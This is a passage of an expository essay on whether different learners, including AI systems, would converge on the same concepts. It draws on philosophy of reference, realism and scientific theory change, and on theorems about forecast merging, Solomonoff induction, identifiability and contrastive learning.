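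One worry about the proposal is that Lewis thought the most natural properties were those of fundamental physics, yet people had words for cats and stars long before they had any for the properties of quarks. He answered that the best interpretation has to fit what people say as well as use natural referents, and early speakers said nothing that would fit quarks. He also thought that a property is less natural the longer its definition in terms of fundamental properties. By that measure, being a cat is more natural than belonging to an arbitrary collection of objects, because its definition, though very long, would be far shorter.

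Naturalness also doesn't settle every question about reference. If the universe consisted of two perfectly matching halves, an interpretation that swapped them would use referents just as natural as the originals. Lewis also expected some ordinary indeterminacy. He cited Hartry Field's example of Newton's word "mass", which has two good candidate referents in relativity theory, one that depends on an object's speed and one that doesn't.

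If reference magnetism is correct, it helps explain how learners with different theories could refer to the same things. A child and a chemist have very different beliefs about gold, but both can use the word to refer to the same natural kind. This explanation works only when each learner's use of the word fits that kind reasonably well, and it doesn't give anyone a way to check what an unfamiliar learner's words refer to.

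### Rabbits and rabbit parts

In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. Quine imagined a linguist studying an unknown language. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "gavagai". The linguist translates this as "rabbit", but the word could also mean "undetached rabbit part" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit". Whenever a rabbit is there, so are its parts and a stage of its life, and pointing at one means pointing at all of them.

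The linguist might point to the rabbit's ear and then its foot and ask whether this is the same gavagai. A "yes" seems to rule out "rabbit part" as the translation. But the linguist also has to translate the local word for "same", which might mean "belongs to the same animal as". The linguist can make each translation of "gavagai" fit everything the speakers do by adjusting the translation of other words in this way. Quine thought the meaning of words had to show up in people's behaviour, so he concluded there was no hidden fact about which translation was right. He called this the inscrutability of reference and applied it to our own language too.

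Reference magnetism helps much less here than it did with cats and cherries. Lewis himself thought that rabbit stages and undetached rabbit parts were only slightly less natural than rabbits, if at all. Causal connections don't help much either, since a rabbit can't cause anyone to speak without its parts being involved.

Experiments with chicks and babies are good evidence that the tendency to treat things as connected wholes doesn't come from language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an experiment with newly hatched chicks that had imprinted on an object whose middle was hidden. The next day, researchers offered them a connected version of the object and a version with a gap where the hidden part had been, and the chicks approached the connected one. Four-month-old babies also seem to expect partly hidden objects to continue behind whatever hides them. These results don't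 refute Quine, because a chick that tracked connected groups of undetached parts would also approach the connected version.

Whether a word refers to rabbits or to undetached rabbit parts may not matter much in practice. Someone who feeds a rabbit also feeds all its undetached parts. Inscrutability of reference would become a problem only if somebody asked for a count, since one rabbit has many parts.

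### Three objects or seven

Putnam came to put less weight on models and more on disagreements about counting, which he discussed under the name of conceptual relativity. *The model-theoretic argument unlocked* (1995) quotes his remark about this change.

In one of his cases, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells it, Ernie looks into a bag, sees three coins and nothing else, and says there are exactly three objects in it. Maxi looks and says there are seven. She accepts a version of mereology, the theory of parts and wholes, on which any things at all make up a further thing, called their sum. If the coins are a, b and c, her objects are

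a, b, c, a+b, a+c, b+c and a+b+c.

With n coins, Maxi would count 2ⁿ − 1 objects. She and Ernie agree about what the bag weighs and what will happen if somebody tips it out. They can also translate each other's claims. When Maxi says that some object in the bag weighs 12 grams, Ernie can take her to mean that one or more of the coins together weigh 12 grams. When Ernie says there are three objects, Maxi can take him to mean that three of the objects she counts aren't sums of others.

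Perhaps they just use "object" differently. But we can state Ernie's claim without that word, taking the contents of the bag to be everything there is:

∃x ∃y ∃z [x ≠ y ∧ y ≠ z ∧ x ≠ z ∧ ∀w (w = x ∨ w = y ∨ w = z)].

This means that there are three different things and everything is one of them, which Maxi denies. If the two differ only in what they mean by their words, they must mean different things by "there is" and "everything". Putnam thought that we can't learn from logic or any science whether sums exist, and that "we can decide to say either". The American philosopher Peter van Inwagen objected that the two descriptions are straightforwardly incompatible, so they can't be equally good descriptions of one world.

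A realist might compare the world to dough that people can cut into different shapes. Putnam, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's notes, replied by asking what the parts of the dough are. Ernie and Maxi would give different answers, so the comparison doesn't settle their disagreement.

Carnap had already offered a way to avoid taking sides in *Empiricism, Semantics, and Ontology* (1950). To talk about some kind of thing, people adopt a framework, which is a way of speaking with rules for answering questions about it. Internal questions arise within a framework, such as whether there is a white piece of paper on the desk, which can be answered by looking. An external question asks whether the things in the framework are real at all. Carnap thought this question was wrongly framed, because to be real in the scientific sense is to be an element of the framework. On this view,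 three is correct in Ernie's framework and seven is correct in Maxi's, and they can only ask which framework is more useful. It is less clear what a framework is. *Carnapian frameworks* (Broughton 2021) discusses Eklund's suggestion that it is simply a natural language, like English.

The American philosopher Eli Hirsch reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. His view, called quantifier variance, is that "there is" could have many meanings, and that people could use any of them to describe the world correctly. On this view, Maxi and Ernie each say something true in their own language, and each should accept that the other does too. Hirsch says the same about a dispute over how things last through time. One side thinks a chair has temporal parts, rather like the frames of a film, and the other thinks the whole chair is there at every moment.

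Hirsch considers himself a realist, since changing what "there is" means doesn't create or destroy any coins. Sider disagrees about what realism requires. He accepts that "there is" could have many meanings but thinks one of them matches the structure of the world best, just as "green" matches it better than "grue" does. He thinks whether composite objects exist is as substantive a question as whether extraterrestrials exist.

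The coin translations succeed, which makes Hirsch's view attractive, but other translations can be less secure. One theory of time might start with instants and treat intervals as sets of instants, while another starts with intervals and constructs instants from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Cinderella's carriage, which turns into a pumpkin at midnight. With only intervals, it is a carriage before midnight and a pumpkin after, and there is nothing more to say. With instants, we can also ask which it is at exactly midnight. The theory that starts with instants might capture a fact that the other misses, or the extra question might be a quirk of talking about instants. Thomas Barrett and Hans Halvorson argue that a geometry of points and a geometry of regions express the same, more comprehensive theory, which would make them like Cartesian and polar coordinates.

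### Two learners who count differently

Imagine that Ernie and Maxi are two learners who agree on every prediction but never on how many objects there are. For Carnap, they have no factual dispute. If both ended up counting three, that would show only that this way of counting is convenient, perhaps because coins can roll away separately. On Hirsch's view, both descriptions are true, so the two can keep disagreeing on the count without either having failed to learn something about the world. An outsider who already understood Ernie would need a way to translate what Maxi says but would have no reason to correct it.

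If two AI systems count different numbers of objects, van Inwagen would say that at least one of them is wrong. Sider would say that at least one is either wrong or using an inferior notion of existence. But no prediction would reveal the error. If Sider is right, the claim that the world has one correct description is safe, but the claim that capable AI systems would converge on it is harder to defend, because a learner judged only on its predictions has no reason to prefer the correct count. Quine would add that even if both systems counted three objects, this wouldn't show that they were counting the same things.

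The difference could still affect what the learners do. Suppose each is told to get as many objects as possible, and must choose between a bag with three coins and a bag equally likely to hold four coins or one. Ernie expects 2.5 objects from the uncertain bag, so he takes the certain three. Maxi counts seven objects in the certain bag. In the uncertain bag, she counts fifteen if there are four coins and one if there is one coin, for an average of eight, so she takes the gamble. They agree about every coin and every probability, but the same instruction leads them to choose different bags. If Hirsch is right, they had different goals because "object" means different things to them, and whoever wrote the instruction could have avoided the problem by asking for coins.

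## What the history of science shows about convergence

Unlike Ernie and Maxi, who never had to change their minds about what was in the bag, scientists have repeatedly replaced one account of what the world contains with another over the past four centuries, usually while getting better at prediction. If learners do converge on a correct description, the history of science should show some sign of it.

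### Success without truth

Many philosophers take the success of science as evidence that its theories are at least roughly true. Putnam wrote in 1975 that realism is "the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle", and philosophers now call this the no-miracles argument. For example, physicists' predictions of the strength of an electron's magnetism match measurements to better than one part in a billion. If nothing like an electron existed, such close agreement would be an astonishing coincidence.

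The American philosopher Larry Laudan thought the history of science counted against convergence. In *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981), he listed twelve theories that had once been successful but whose central terms named things that, as far as anyone can now tell, don't exist. In the caloric theory, for example, heat was a fluid that flowed from hot things to cold ones. The theory explained conduction and radiation, and Pierre-Simon Laplace used it to correct Newton's figure for the speed of sound, which was about 15 per cent too low. In the phlogiston theory, burning things gave off a substance called phlogiston.

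Laudan's best case is the theory that light is a vibration in the ether, a medium supposed to fill all of space. Augustin Fresnel's version implied that the shadow of a small disc should have a bright spot at its centre. Siméon Poisson thought this absurd, but François Arago did the experiment and saw the spot. Laudan considered this a clear empirical success.

Laudan also gave examples of theories that were right about what exists but had little success. Most chemists gave up on atoms in the eighteenth century because the atomic theory explained so little, and Alfred Wegener's theory of moving continents was unsuccessful for about thirty years. Laudan judged the ether theories of the 1830s and 1840s more successful than the atomic theory of the same period. So a learner in 1840 that decided what exists by predictive success would have accepted the ether and rejected atoms.

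### Counting abandoned theories

The pessimistic induction generalises from cases like these to conclude that today's successful theories will probably turn out to be false, as past ones did. The idea is older than Laudan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* quotes Leo Tolstoy, who predicted in 1893 that later generations would look on some of the science of his day much as his own looked on medieval scholasticism. Laudan guessed, without counting, that for every successful theory whose terms refer to real things, there were half a dozen whose terms don't.

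Even if his guess is right, it proves less than it seems to. The philosopher Peter Lewis pointed out that false theories may be much more common than true ones. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 theories are true, and that all the true ones succeed, along with 5 per cent of the false ones. Then 20 of the successful theories are true and 49 are false. Most successful theories are false in this example, but learning that a theory is successful still raises the probability that it is true from 2 per cent to 29 per cent.

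The no-miracles argument has the same weakness, because it also depends on how common true theories were to begin with. In *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy*, Magnus and Callender use this to explain why realists and their opponents have been talking past one another. Nobody knows the proportion of true theories, and people who disagree about it can reasonably draw opposite conclusions from the same history.

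Moti Mizrahi tried to improve on hand-picked lists by collecting 124 theories and choosing 40 at random. He found that scientists currently accept 72 per cent of the 40 and have abandoned 15 per cent. This is decent evidence that Laudan's list isn't typical, but weaker evidence that the accepted theories are true, because a similar survey in 1840 would have counted the ether theory as accepted.

### Theories that nobody has thought of

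The philosopher Kyle Stanford made a different historical argument in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006). Scientists can only choose the best of the theories they have thought of. Stanford argued that they have repeatedly failed to think of serious alternatives that fitted their evidence about as well, including some that later scientists accepted.

Many of Stanford's examples come from the study of heredity. Charles Darwin proposed that every part of the body sheds tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and pass to the offspring. On this theory, a parent's body causes the child's body to resemble it. Stanford argues that Darwin never seriously considered the alternative that parent and child resemble each other because both grew from hereditary material passed down the family line. If scientists today are missing alternatives in the same way, the success of their theories is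 a poor guide to what exists.

The strength of this argument depends on who is searching for hypotheses. A learner that could consider far more of them than Darwin could might miss fewer of the good ones. But nobody knows how many good hypotheses there are to miss, so it is hard to tell how much a better search would help.

### The parts that survived

Realists usually answer Laudan and Stanford by defending only some parts of past theories. Philip Kitcher and Stathis Psillos argue that a successful prediction supports only the parts of a theory that helped to produce it, and that later theories kept those parts. For example, Laplace's calculation of the speed of sound depended on the assumption that sound waves compress air too quickly for the heat to escape, but not on the assumption that heat is a fluid.

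Stanford objected that this result is almost guaranteed. Realists use current theories to decide which parts of an old theory were true, and he thinks they also use them to decide which parts produced its success, so it is no surprise when the answers match.

Psillos replied that one can often identify the source of a theory's success without knowing what replaced it. For example, the point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun moves slightly with each orbit. Newton's theory accounts for 531 arcseconds of this movement per century, and physicists knew which assumptions produced that figure before Einstein had a rival theory. Einstein then kept Newton's law as an approximation and explained the remaining 43 arcseconds.

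The Mercury example is a good answer to the charge of circularity. However, realists would also need to identify the parts of today's theories that will survive, and they have made less progress on this. Vickers (2013) considers a method for identifying at least some of these parts in advance. In later work he suggested replacing any assumption with a weaker one that it implies, if the weaker one is enough for the prediction. He noticed that this process might not stop until only the mathematics is left.

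### Fresnel's equation

The British philosopher John Worrall was content to claim no more than that. In 1989 he revived Henri Poincaré's argument from 1900, using the same example from optics.

Suppose a ray of light hits a pane of glass at an angle i, measured from a line perpendicular to the glass. Some of it reflects, and the rest bends and continues through the glass at a smaller angle r. For light that vibrates parallel to the surface, let I, R and X be the amplitudes of the incoming, reflected and transmitted waves. In 1823 Fresnel gave the equation

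R / I = −sin(i − r) / sin(i + r).

If i is 45 degrees and the glass is ordinary window glass, then r is about 28 degrees and R/I is about −0.30. Brightness depends on the square of the amplitude, so the glass reflects about 9 per cent of this light. (The minus sign means that the reflected wave is upside down.)

Fresnel took the amplitudes to measure how far the ether swings from side to side. In James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, from the 1860s, they measure the strength of an oscillating electric field. The equation is the same in both theories. Maxwell still believed in an ether, but physicists dropped the ether after Einstein's work of 1905 and kept the equation.

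The derivations show why it survived. Fresnel assumed that the ether's sideways motion just outside the glass matches the motion just inside, and that energy is conserved. With his assumption that ether is denser in glass, this gives

I + R = X  and  (I − R) sin r cos i = X sin i cos r.

In Maxwell's theory, the left-hand equation holds because the electric field has to match across the surface, and the right-hand equation holds because the magnetic field has to match too. Replacing X with I + R in the right-hand equation and rearranging gives Fresnel's result.

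Worrall concluded that the continuity between Fresnel's theory of light and Maxwell's was "one of form or structure, not of content". He therefore defended epistemic structural realism, which is meant to explain both why Fresnel's theory worked and why its ontology didn't last.

Saatsi (2005) thinks a realist can go somewhat further and claim that Fresnel was right about certain properties of light that quite different underlying things could have. Anything whose vibrations satisfy the pair of equations above will reflect in the same way, whether it is a jelly or a field. Psillos goes further still and argues that "ether" referred to the electromagnetic field all along. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, such generous accounts of reference can imply that Aristotle was referring to paths through curved spacetime whenever he discussed falling objects.

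Fresnel's equation is unusual in having survived intact. More often an old equation survives only as an approximation, as Newton's law of gravity does in Einstein's theory. Some of the old mathematics may not survive at all. Nineteenth-century physicists had equations for the density and compressibility of the ether, and Laudan pointed out that a later theory can't assign values to a variable it doesn't contain. So the record supports a modest kind of convergence, in which the relations that produce successful predictions tend to last, at least approximately.

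### Newman's objection

Russell had claimed that science reveals only the structure of the unobservable world. Newman objected in 1928 that knowing only structure might amount to knowing almost nothing. Almost any things can have a given structure if there are enough of them, just as the theory about a wizard and two ghosts came out true of a spoon and two forks.

Suppose all we know about four unobservable things is that some relation puts them in a row. In logic, any set of pairs is a relation, so any four things have a relation that puts them in a row. For a spoon, Mars, a sneeze and the number 7, one such relation is the set of pairs (spoon, Mars), (Mars, sneeze) and (sneeze, 7). The claim that such a relation exists therefore tells us only that there are at least four things.

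Structural realists often state their view using a device from the British philosopher Frank Ramsey, which connects the structure to observations. Write a theory as Π(O, T), where O stands for its observational terms and T for its theoretical ones, like "ether". Its Ramsey sentence is

∃t Π(O, t).

This replaces "the ether does such-and-such" with "something does such-and-such" and leaves the claims about what people will observe unchanged. *The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism* (2013) argues that such a sentence states more than how many things there are. It can be false, because its predictions can fail. But if the predictions are correct and there are enough things in the world, some relation or other will make the rest of it true. In *Empirical Adequacy and Ramsification*, Ketland discusses William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman's conclusion that this leaves no interesting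 position between realism and its rejection.

Structuralists have replied in several ways. Worrall and Elie Zahar accept that a Ramsey sentence expresses only empirical content, but think this is enough for a kind of realism. In *Is Structure Not Enough?*, Votsis argues that Newman never showed that structural claims are uninformative, and that they may be the most we can hope for. Joseph Melia and Juha Saatsi suggest requiring the relations to be natural or causally significant. Ladyman, an ontic structural realist, denies that a relation is just a set of pairs. He thinks structure includes what would happen in other circumstances.

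Melia and Saatsi's suggestion deals with the spoon and the sneeze, since no natural relation connects them. Demopoulos objected that theories also make significant claims about relations that aren't natural. A structuralist who adopts the suggestion also has to accept the distinction between natural and arbitrary groupings that Goodman and Dasgupta questioned. Accepting it may still be worthwhile, because without some such restriction, the claim that two learners have found the same structure in the unobservable world would add very little to the claim that they make the same predictions.

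### Theories that make the same predictions

Sometimes physicists keep two theories that agree on every prediction. The standard example is classical mechanics, which has a Lagrangian version and a Hamiltonian version. Consider a weight of mass m on a spring of stiffness k, at a distance x from its resting position. The Lagrangian version describes it by its position x and velocity v, using

L = ½mv² − ½kx².

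Of all the ways the weight could get from one place to another in a given time, it takes one for which the total of L over the journey is stationary, which means that tiny changes to the path make almost no difference to the total. The Hamiltonian version uses position and momentum p instead:

H = p²/2m + ½kx².

Its rules describe how the state changes from one moment to the next: x changes at the rate p/m, and p changes at the rate −kx. Both versions imply that the weight's acceleration is −kx/m, so they predict the same motion.

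They suggest rather different pictures of nature. The Lagrangian version compares whole journeys, including where they end, whereas the Hamiltonian version needs only the present state. Philosophers disagree about whether one is more faithful to the world. Jill North argued in 2009 that the Hamiltonian version needs less mathematical structure and so probably describes the world's real structure better. Erik Curiel replied in 2014 that classical mechanics is Lagrangian. Thomas Barrett has since argued that the comparison depends on how one formulates each theory, and that they are equivalent on some reasonable formulations. (Researchers have also tested which version AI systems choose.)

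I think Barrett's view is persuasive for the spring, because p = mv and H = pv − L convert either description into the other without losing anything.

By the earlier test, they are notational variants, like Cartesian and polar coordinates. In some other systems, the momentum doesn't determine the velocity, so the conversion breaks down and the question is more open.

String theory, an unconfirmed theory in which particles are tiny vibrating strings, contains a stranger case called T-duality. Suppose one dimension of space is a circle of radius R. A closed string can travel round the circle, which contributes n/R to its energy for some whole number n, and it can also wrap round the circle w times, which contributes wR. (These are in the theory's natural units.) In the simplest version, the two contributions combine as

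(n/R)² + (wR)².

If R is 2, a string with n = 3 and w = 1 gives 2.25 + 4 = 6.25. If R is ½, a string with n = 1 and w = 3 gives 4 + 2.25 = 6.25. Swapping n with w and R with 1/R never changes the total. The rest of the theory matches too, so no experiment could distinguish the large circle from the small one.

Nick Huggett argues that the two descriptions therefore have the same physical content, and that the circle has no definite radius of the kind they seem to disagree about. James Read and Thomas Møller-Nielsen are more cautious. They think a perfect translation doesn't by itself show this, and that physicists should first work out what single world both descriptions could be about. On either view, if one learner settled on the large circle and another on the small circle, their theories needn't conflict, but neither learner could read the size of the dimension directly from its theory.

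Quantum mechanics is a harder case for the claim that the world has one correct description. In David Bohm's version, particles always have definite positions and a wave guides them. In the usual textbook version, they generally have no definite position until someone measures it. The two make the same predictions for ordinary laboratory experiments, but no formula turns a world with definite positions into one without them.

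### Whether science could have gone otherwise

Louis de Broglie presented an early form of Bohm's theory in 1927, and most physicists ignored it. The philosopher James Cushing argued in 1994 that it could have become the standard theory if events in the 1920s had gone slightly differently. If he is right, physicists' agreement on the textbook version of quantum mechanics is partly due to luck.

The American sociologist Robert Merton thought luck mattered much less for discoveries in general. In 1961 he argued that it is normal for several people to make the same discovery independently. He and Elinor Barber had studied 264 such cases, 179 with two discoverers and the rest with more. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, for instance, and Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both thought of natural selection.

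The numbers make these discoverers look more independent than they were. Darwin and Wallace were both English naturalists who had travelled in the tropics and read Thomas Malthus on population. It can also be unclear whether two people discovered the same thing. In a 1959 study of the conservation of energy, Thomas Kuhn found that its supposed co-discoverers had often said quite different things, which looked alike only to later readers. Merton's cases are good evidence that a discovery rarely depends on one person, but much weaker evidence that a different scientific culture would have made the same discovery.

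In *The Social Construction of What?* (1999), the Canadian philosopher Ian Hacking discussed Andrew Pickering's claim that physics could have developed without quarks and been just as successful. Hacking took the dispute to be about whether a successful investigation of roughly the same subject would have had to reach equivalent results, since nobody doubts that scientists could have asked different questions, or none. He leaned towards thinking that it would, and gave himself a 2 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 meant the strongest belief that the results were contingent.

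A claim like Pickering's is hard to make convincing without describing the alternative science, and few people have tried to describe it. Hasok Chang did. His *Is Water H₂O?* (2012) argues that chemists gave up phlogiston too soon. The phlogiston theory treated burning, breathing and the conversion of metals to powdery "calxes" as one kind of process and the smelting of ore as its reverse, and chemists still accept this grouping. It also had an explanation for why metals resemble one another, namely that they are all rich in phlogiston. Antoine Lavoisier's rival theory had errors of its own, including caloric and the claim that all acids contain oxygen.

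Chang thinks that if chemists had kept phlogiston, they might have learned some things sooner, particularly about electricity. Modern chemists say that a metal loses electrons when it reacts with oxygen, which is much like saying it gives off phlogiston. But this parallel counts against strong contingency. If phlogiston chemists would have ended up with something like electrons, they would have reached much the same theory by a different route. They would also have needed something like oxygen to explain why metals gain weight when they turn into calxes.

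Nobody can rerun the history of science to see whether it would reach the same conclusions. The nearest substitute is to compare people who investigated the same thing without any contact. Babylonian and Maya astronomers both tracked Venus, and both found that it goes through five cycles of about 584 days in eight years. They used different number systems and calendars, so their agreement is good evidence that the pattern is real. But both peoples also associated Venus with gods, probably because of something they shared as human beings. Historical records can't show whether investigators with different minds would have found the same cycle without associating the planet with gods, because every investigator in those records was human.

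## What theorems say data can and cannot settle

Even without non-human investigators to study, mathematicians can prove theorems about every learner of a certain kind, whatever its senses or culture. These theorems all rest on assumptions, and some assume a list of variables at the outset, though learners might disagree about which variables to use.

### When forecasts merge

Suppose two people start with very different opinions and then watch the same events. In *Merging of Opinions with Increasing Information* (1962), the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that their forecasts will come together under one condition. Let P be a forecaster's probabilities and Q the true ones. The condition is that P gives zero probability only to events that also have zero probability under Q. Then, with probability 1,

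sup |P(A | x₁, …, xₙ) − Q(A | x₁, …, xₙ)| → 0 as n → ∞,

where x₁ to xₙ are the observations so far and "sup" takes the largest gap over all future events A. Two forecasters who both meet the condition end up agreeing with the truth, and therefore with each other.

A learner meets the condition if it gives the truth some positive probability at the start. Suppose a learner gives "all emeralds are green" only a 1 per cent chance and spreads the other 99 per cent over versions of grue, with half on new emeralds turning out blue from next year, a quarter on the year after, and so on. Each year in which new emeralds are green refutes one version. After ten such years, the remaining versions are those that started with a combined probability of 0.99/2¹⁰, or about 0.1 per cent, so by Bayes' rule the probability that all emeralds are green has risen to about 91 per cent. If all emeralds are green,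 a learner that gave this any chance at all can't keep favouring later dates forever. But the theorem puts no limit on how long this takes, and if the learner had put most of its 99 per cent on dates thousands of years away, its probability for green would hardly have changed after ten years.

The condition is also stricter than it looks. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability exactly 0.7, and a forecaster starts out thinking every probability between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The share of heads will converge to 0.7, but the forecaster gives zero probability to that exact limit, as it does to any other. Its forecast for the next toss will approach 0.7, but its forecasts about the infinite future will never merge with the truth.

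### Solomonoff's universal forecaster

In 1964 the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff described a forecaster that gives every computable pattern a chance. Take a universal computer U, which can run any program, and choose its program by tossing a coin for each bit. The probability of some data x is the chance that the output begins with x:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), summed over the programs p that make U print x first.

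Short programs count for most of the total. Suppose the data are a string of 0s and 1s from a computable process, and the shortest description of that process on U takes K bits. The squared errors of Solomonoff's forecasts, added up over the whole infinite string, then have an expected total of at most about 0.35K. If K is 1,000, the forecast will on average be wrong by a half or more on no more than about 1,400 occasions, ever. (No real computer can run this method, because no program can work out in general what every other program will print.)

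Program lengths depend on the choice of U, the reference machine. A machine with grue among its basic instructions would have shorter programs for grue than for green. Any universal machine can imitate any other by running an interpreter, so switching machines changes K by at most the length of the interpreter. An interpreter of 10,000 bits would add about 3,500 to the limit on the total error. That makes no difference in the infinite long run, but an interpreter can be arbitrarily long. For any finite record and any continuation of it, some machine makes that continuation the most probable.

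A learner that also acts may never get the data that would correct it. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter, 2015) describes a reference machine that makes an agent using Solomonoff's method expect disaster if it departs from one particular policy. The agent therefore never tries another policy and never finds out that it was wrong.

Neither theorem implies that learners will agree about latent variables, because both concern only the probabilities of observations. If nobody ever tosses a coin more than twice, Alice's and Bob's forecasts already agree, and the two can draw coins forever without settling what is in the bag. Solomonoff's method has the same limitation. If two programs always print the same data and one is 20 bits shorter, the shorter one has about a million times the weight of the other, and no observation changes that ratio. On a different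 machine, the other program might be the shorter one.

### Sources that can be rotated

A model is identifiable if the distribution of the observations fixes its latent variables, up to stated transformations. A standard example of a model without this property has two people talking while two microphones record mixtures of their voices. Let the voices be s₁ and s₂, and suppose they are independent and each follows a standard Gaussian distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The microphones record

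x₁ = 2s₁ + s₂  and  x₂ = s₁ + 2s₂.

Now rotate the voices by any angle θ:

t₁ = s₁ cos θ + s₂ sin θ  and  t₂ = −s₁ sin θ + s₂ cos θ.

Each new variable has variance cos²θ + sin²θ = 1. Their covariance is −sin θ cos θ + sin θ cos θ = 0, and for jointly Gaussian variables zero covariance means independence. So t₁ and t₂ are also two independent standard Gaussians. At 45 degrees, the recordings in terms of the new variables are

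x₁ = (3t₁ − t₂)/√2  and  x₂ = (3t₁ + t₂)/√2.

On either account, each recording has variance 5 and the two have covariance 4. For Gaussians with mean zero, these numbers determine the whole distribution, so no amount of recording can show whether the sources are two people or two blends of them.

Real voices aren't Gaussian, which makes them easier to separate. Suppose each source is a coin flip worth +1 or −1. The pairs (s₁, s₂) form the four corners of a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees puts the corners on the axes, so t₂ must be zero whenever t₁ isn't. The rotated variables are still uncorrelated but no longer independent, so a learner looking for independent sources can reject them. In 1994 Pierre Comon proved that if at most one source is Gaussian and the mixing is linear and reversible, the sources are identifiable up to order and scale. Two learners who both assume independent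 sources would then find the same ones, though perhaps in a different order or in different units.

However, a camera image isn't just the sum of the objects in it, and the result fails once the mixing can be nonlinear. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed in 1999 that independent sources can then be constructed from almost any data. For example, people's heights and weights can be described by two sources. One is a person's percentile for height, and the other is their percentile for weight among people of the same height. Knowing the first doesn't help predict the second, so the sources are independent, and together they reproduce the data exactly. Starting instead with the percentile for weight, and then taking the percentile for height among people of the same weight, gives a different pair of independent sources that fits just as well.

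*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Francesco Locatello and colleagues, 2019) proved that for any set of independent latent variables, there are infinitely many other sets that give the same observations, with every new variable depending on all the old ones. Unlabelled data alone therefore cannot guarantee what many researchers hoped for, that a network would learn one latent variable for each factor in a picture, such as an object's colour or position. Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets. The random starting point and the training settings affected the results more than the choice of method did. They found no reliable way to identify the good models without labels.

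### What extra information can settle

Later theorems show that the latent variables can be recovered if the learner has additional information. Suppose the two speakers' signals are Gaussian, but the first speaker is louder in the morning and the second in the afternoon, with s₁ and s₂ having variances 4 and 1 before noon and 1 and 4 after it. Rotating the signals by 45 degrees gives mixtures whose covariance is −1.5 in the morning and +1.5 in the afternoon. Only the original voices are independent at both times, so a learner that knows the time can find them.

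In *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2020), Ilyes Khemakhem and colleagues proved a general version that allows nonlinear mixing. They assumed that the learner observes something besides the data, such as the time or a label, and that the latent variables are independent given this information. Their distributions must also come from a certain family and change enough as the time or label changes, and different latent values must never produce the same observation. The latent variables are then identifiable up to their order and a separate rescaling of each. Locatello and colleagues showed in 2020 that pairs of images can serve a similar purpose to the time or label if only some of the factors change between the two images.

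These are reasons to expect learners to converge on concepts as well as predictions, but only if those learners make the same assumptions. Two learners may recover different variables from the same recordings if one assumes the variables are independent within each hour and the other assumes they are independent within each room.

The problem also arises when researchers try to match the concepts in one trained network with those in another. One approach is to make the two sets of concepts have the same overall distribution. Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, found that on real networks this doesn't reliably match the concepts for individual inputs. If the maps between representations and concepts are linear, this approach equates only the covariances, which are what the rotated voices had in common. But it worked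 once the researchers specified which inputs corresponded for as little as 1 per cent of the data.

### Two senses and one kernel

Learners can also use information about which observations occur close together. A contrastive learner is a network that learns to distinguish pairs of observations that occurred close together in time from pairs put together at random. Huh and colleagues proved that, in an idealised world, contrastive learners with different senses end up with the same kernel, the table of similarities between inputs.

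Their world is a sequence of separate events. Let P(a, b) be the probability that observations a and b occur in the same short stretch of time, and P(a) and P(b) their separate probabilities. If a fraction q of the learner's pairs are real, Bayes' rule gives the odds that a pair is real as

q P(a, b) / [(1 − q) P(a) P(b)].

The learner does best if its score for each pair is the logarithm of these odds, which is

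log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + log [q / (1 − q)].

The left-hand term is the pointwise mutual information of a and b, and the right-hand term is the same for every pair. Suppose lightning and thunder each have probability 0.01 and occur together with probability 0.005. They then occur together 50 times as often as they would by chance, so their pointwise mutual information is log 50, or about 3.9. The value is negative for two things that occur together less often than they would by chance.

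A contrastive network scores a and b by taking the inner product of their vectors. With enough data and successful training, this inner product, which is the network's kernel, equals the pointwise mutual information of a and b plus a constant.

If a camera and a microphone each turn every event into exactly one observation, and never turn two events into the same one, then each device only renames the events. Renaming doesn't change how often things occur together, so the values for pictures, sounds and the events themselves are identical. Two networks that never share data therefore end up with the same kernel, which reflects the world.

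The result requires vectors whose inner products equal these values, and such vectors don't exist for every table of numbers. For example, a vector's inner product with itself is never negative. Huh and colleagues prove that suitable vectors exist if the world is "smooth" enough. This condition requires that two different events never occur together more often than chance, as thunder and lightning do, and that all pairs of different events have nearly the same pointwise mutual information. They call the condition somewhat strict and expect that it can be relaxed, since learners could converge without representing the values exactly.

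Even where the proof works, the networks share only similarities between items, not individual variables, because rotating a representation doesn't change its kernel. The kernel also covers only pairs. Suppose two lamps switch on and off at random, and a third is on exactly when one of them is on and the other is off. Any two of the three lamps look independent, so a learner that recorded only pairs couldn't distinguish them from three lamps that all switch at random.

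The proof breaks down when an observation loses information. Suppose a red ball, a blue ball and a bell each have probability 0.1. The red ball and the bell occur together with probability 0.04, and the blue ball and the bell with probability 0.0025. Touch can't distinguish the balls, so it records a single kind of ball that has probability 0.2 and occurs together with the bell with probability 0.0425.

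| Pair | Camera | Touch |
|---|---|---|
| Red ball and bell | log 4 ≈ 1.39 | log 2.125 ≈ 0.75 |
| Blue ball and bell | log 0.25 ≈ −1.39 | log 2.125 ≈ 0.75 |

The camera's values differ and the touch sensor's are equal, so adding a constant can't make the kernels match. Random noise causes a similar problem, because one event can then produce several observations. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that their argument strictly holds only for one-to-one observation. They plausibly conjecture that otherwise two models will agree only up to a limit set by how much information their inputs share and by each model's capacity.

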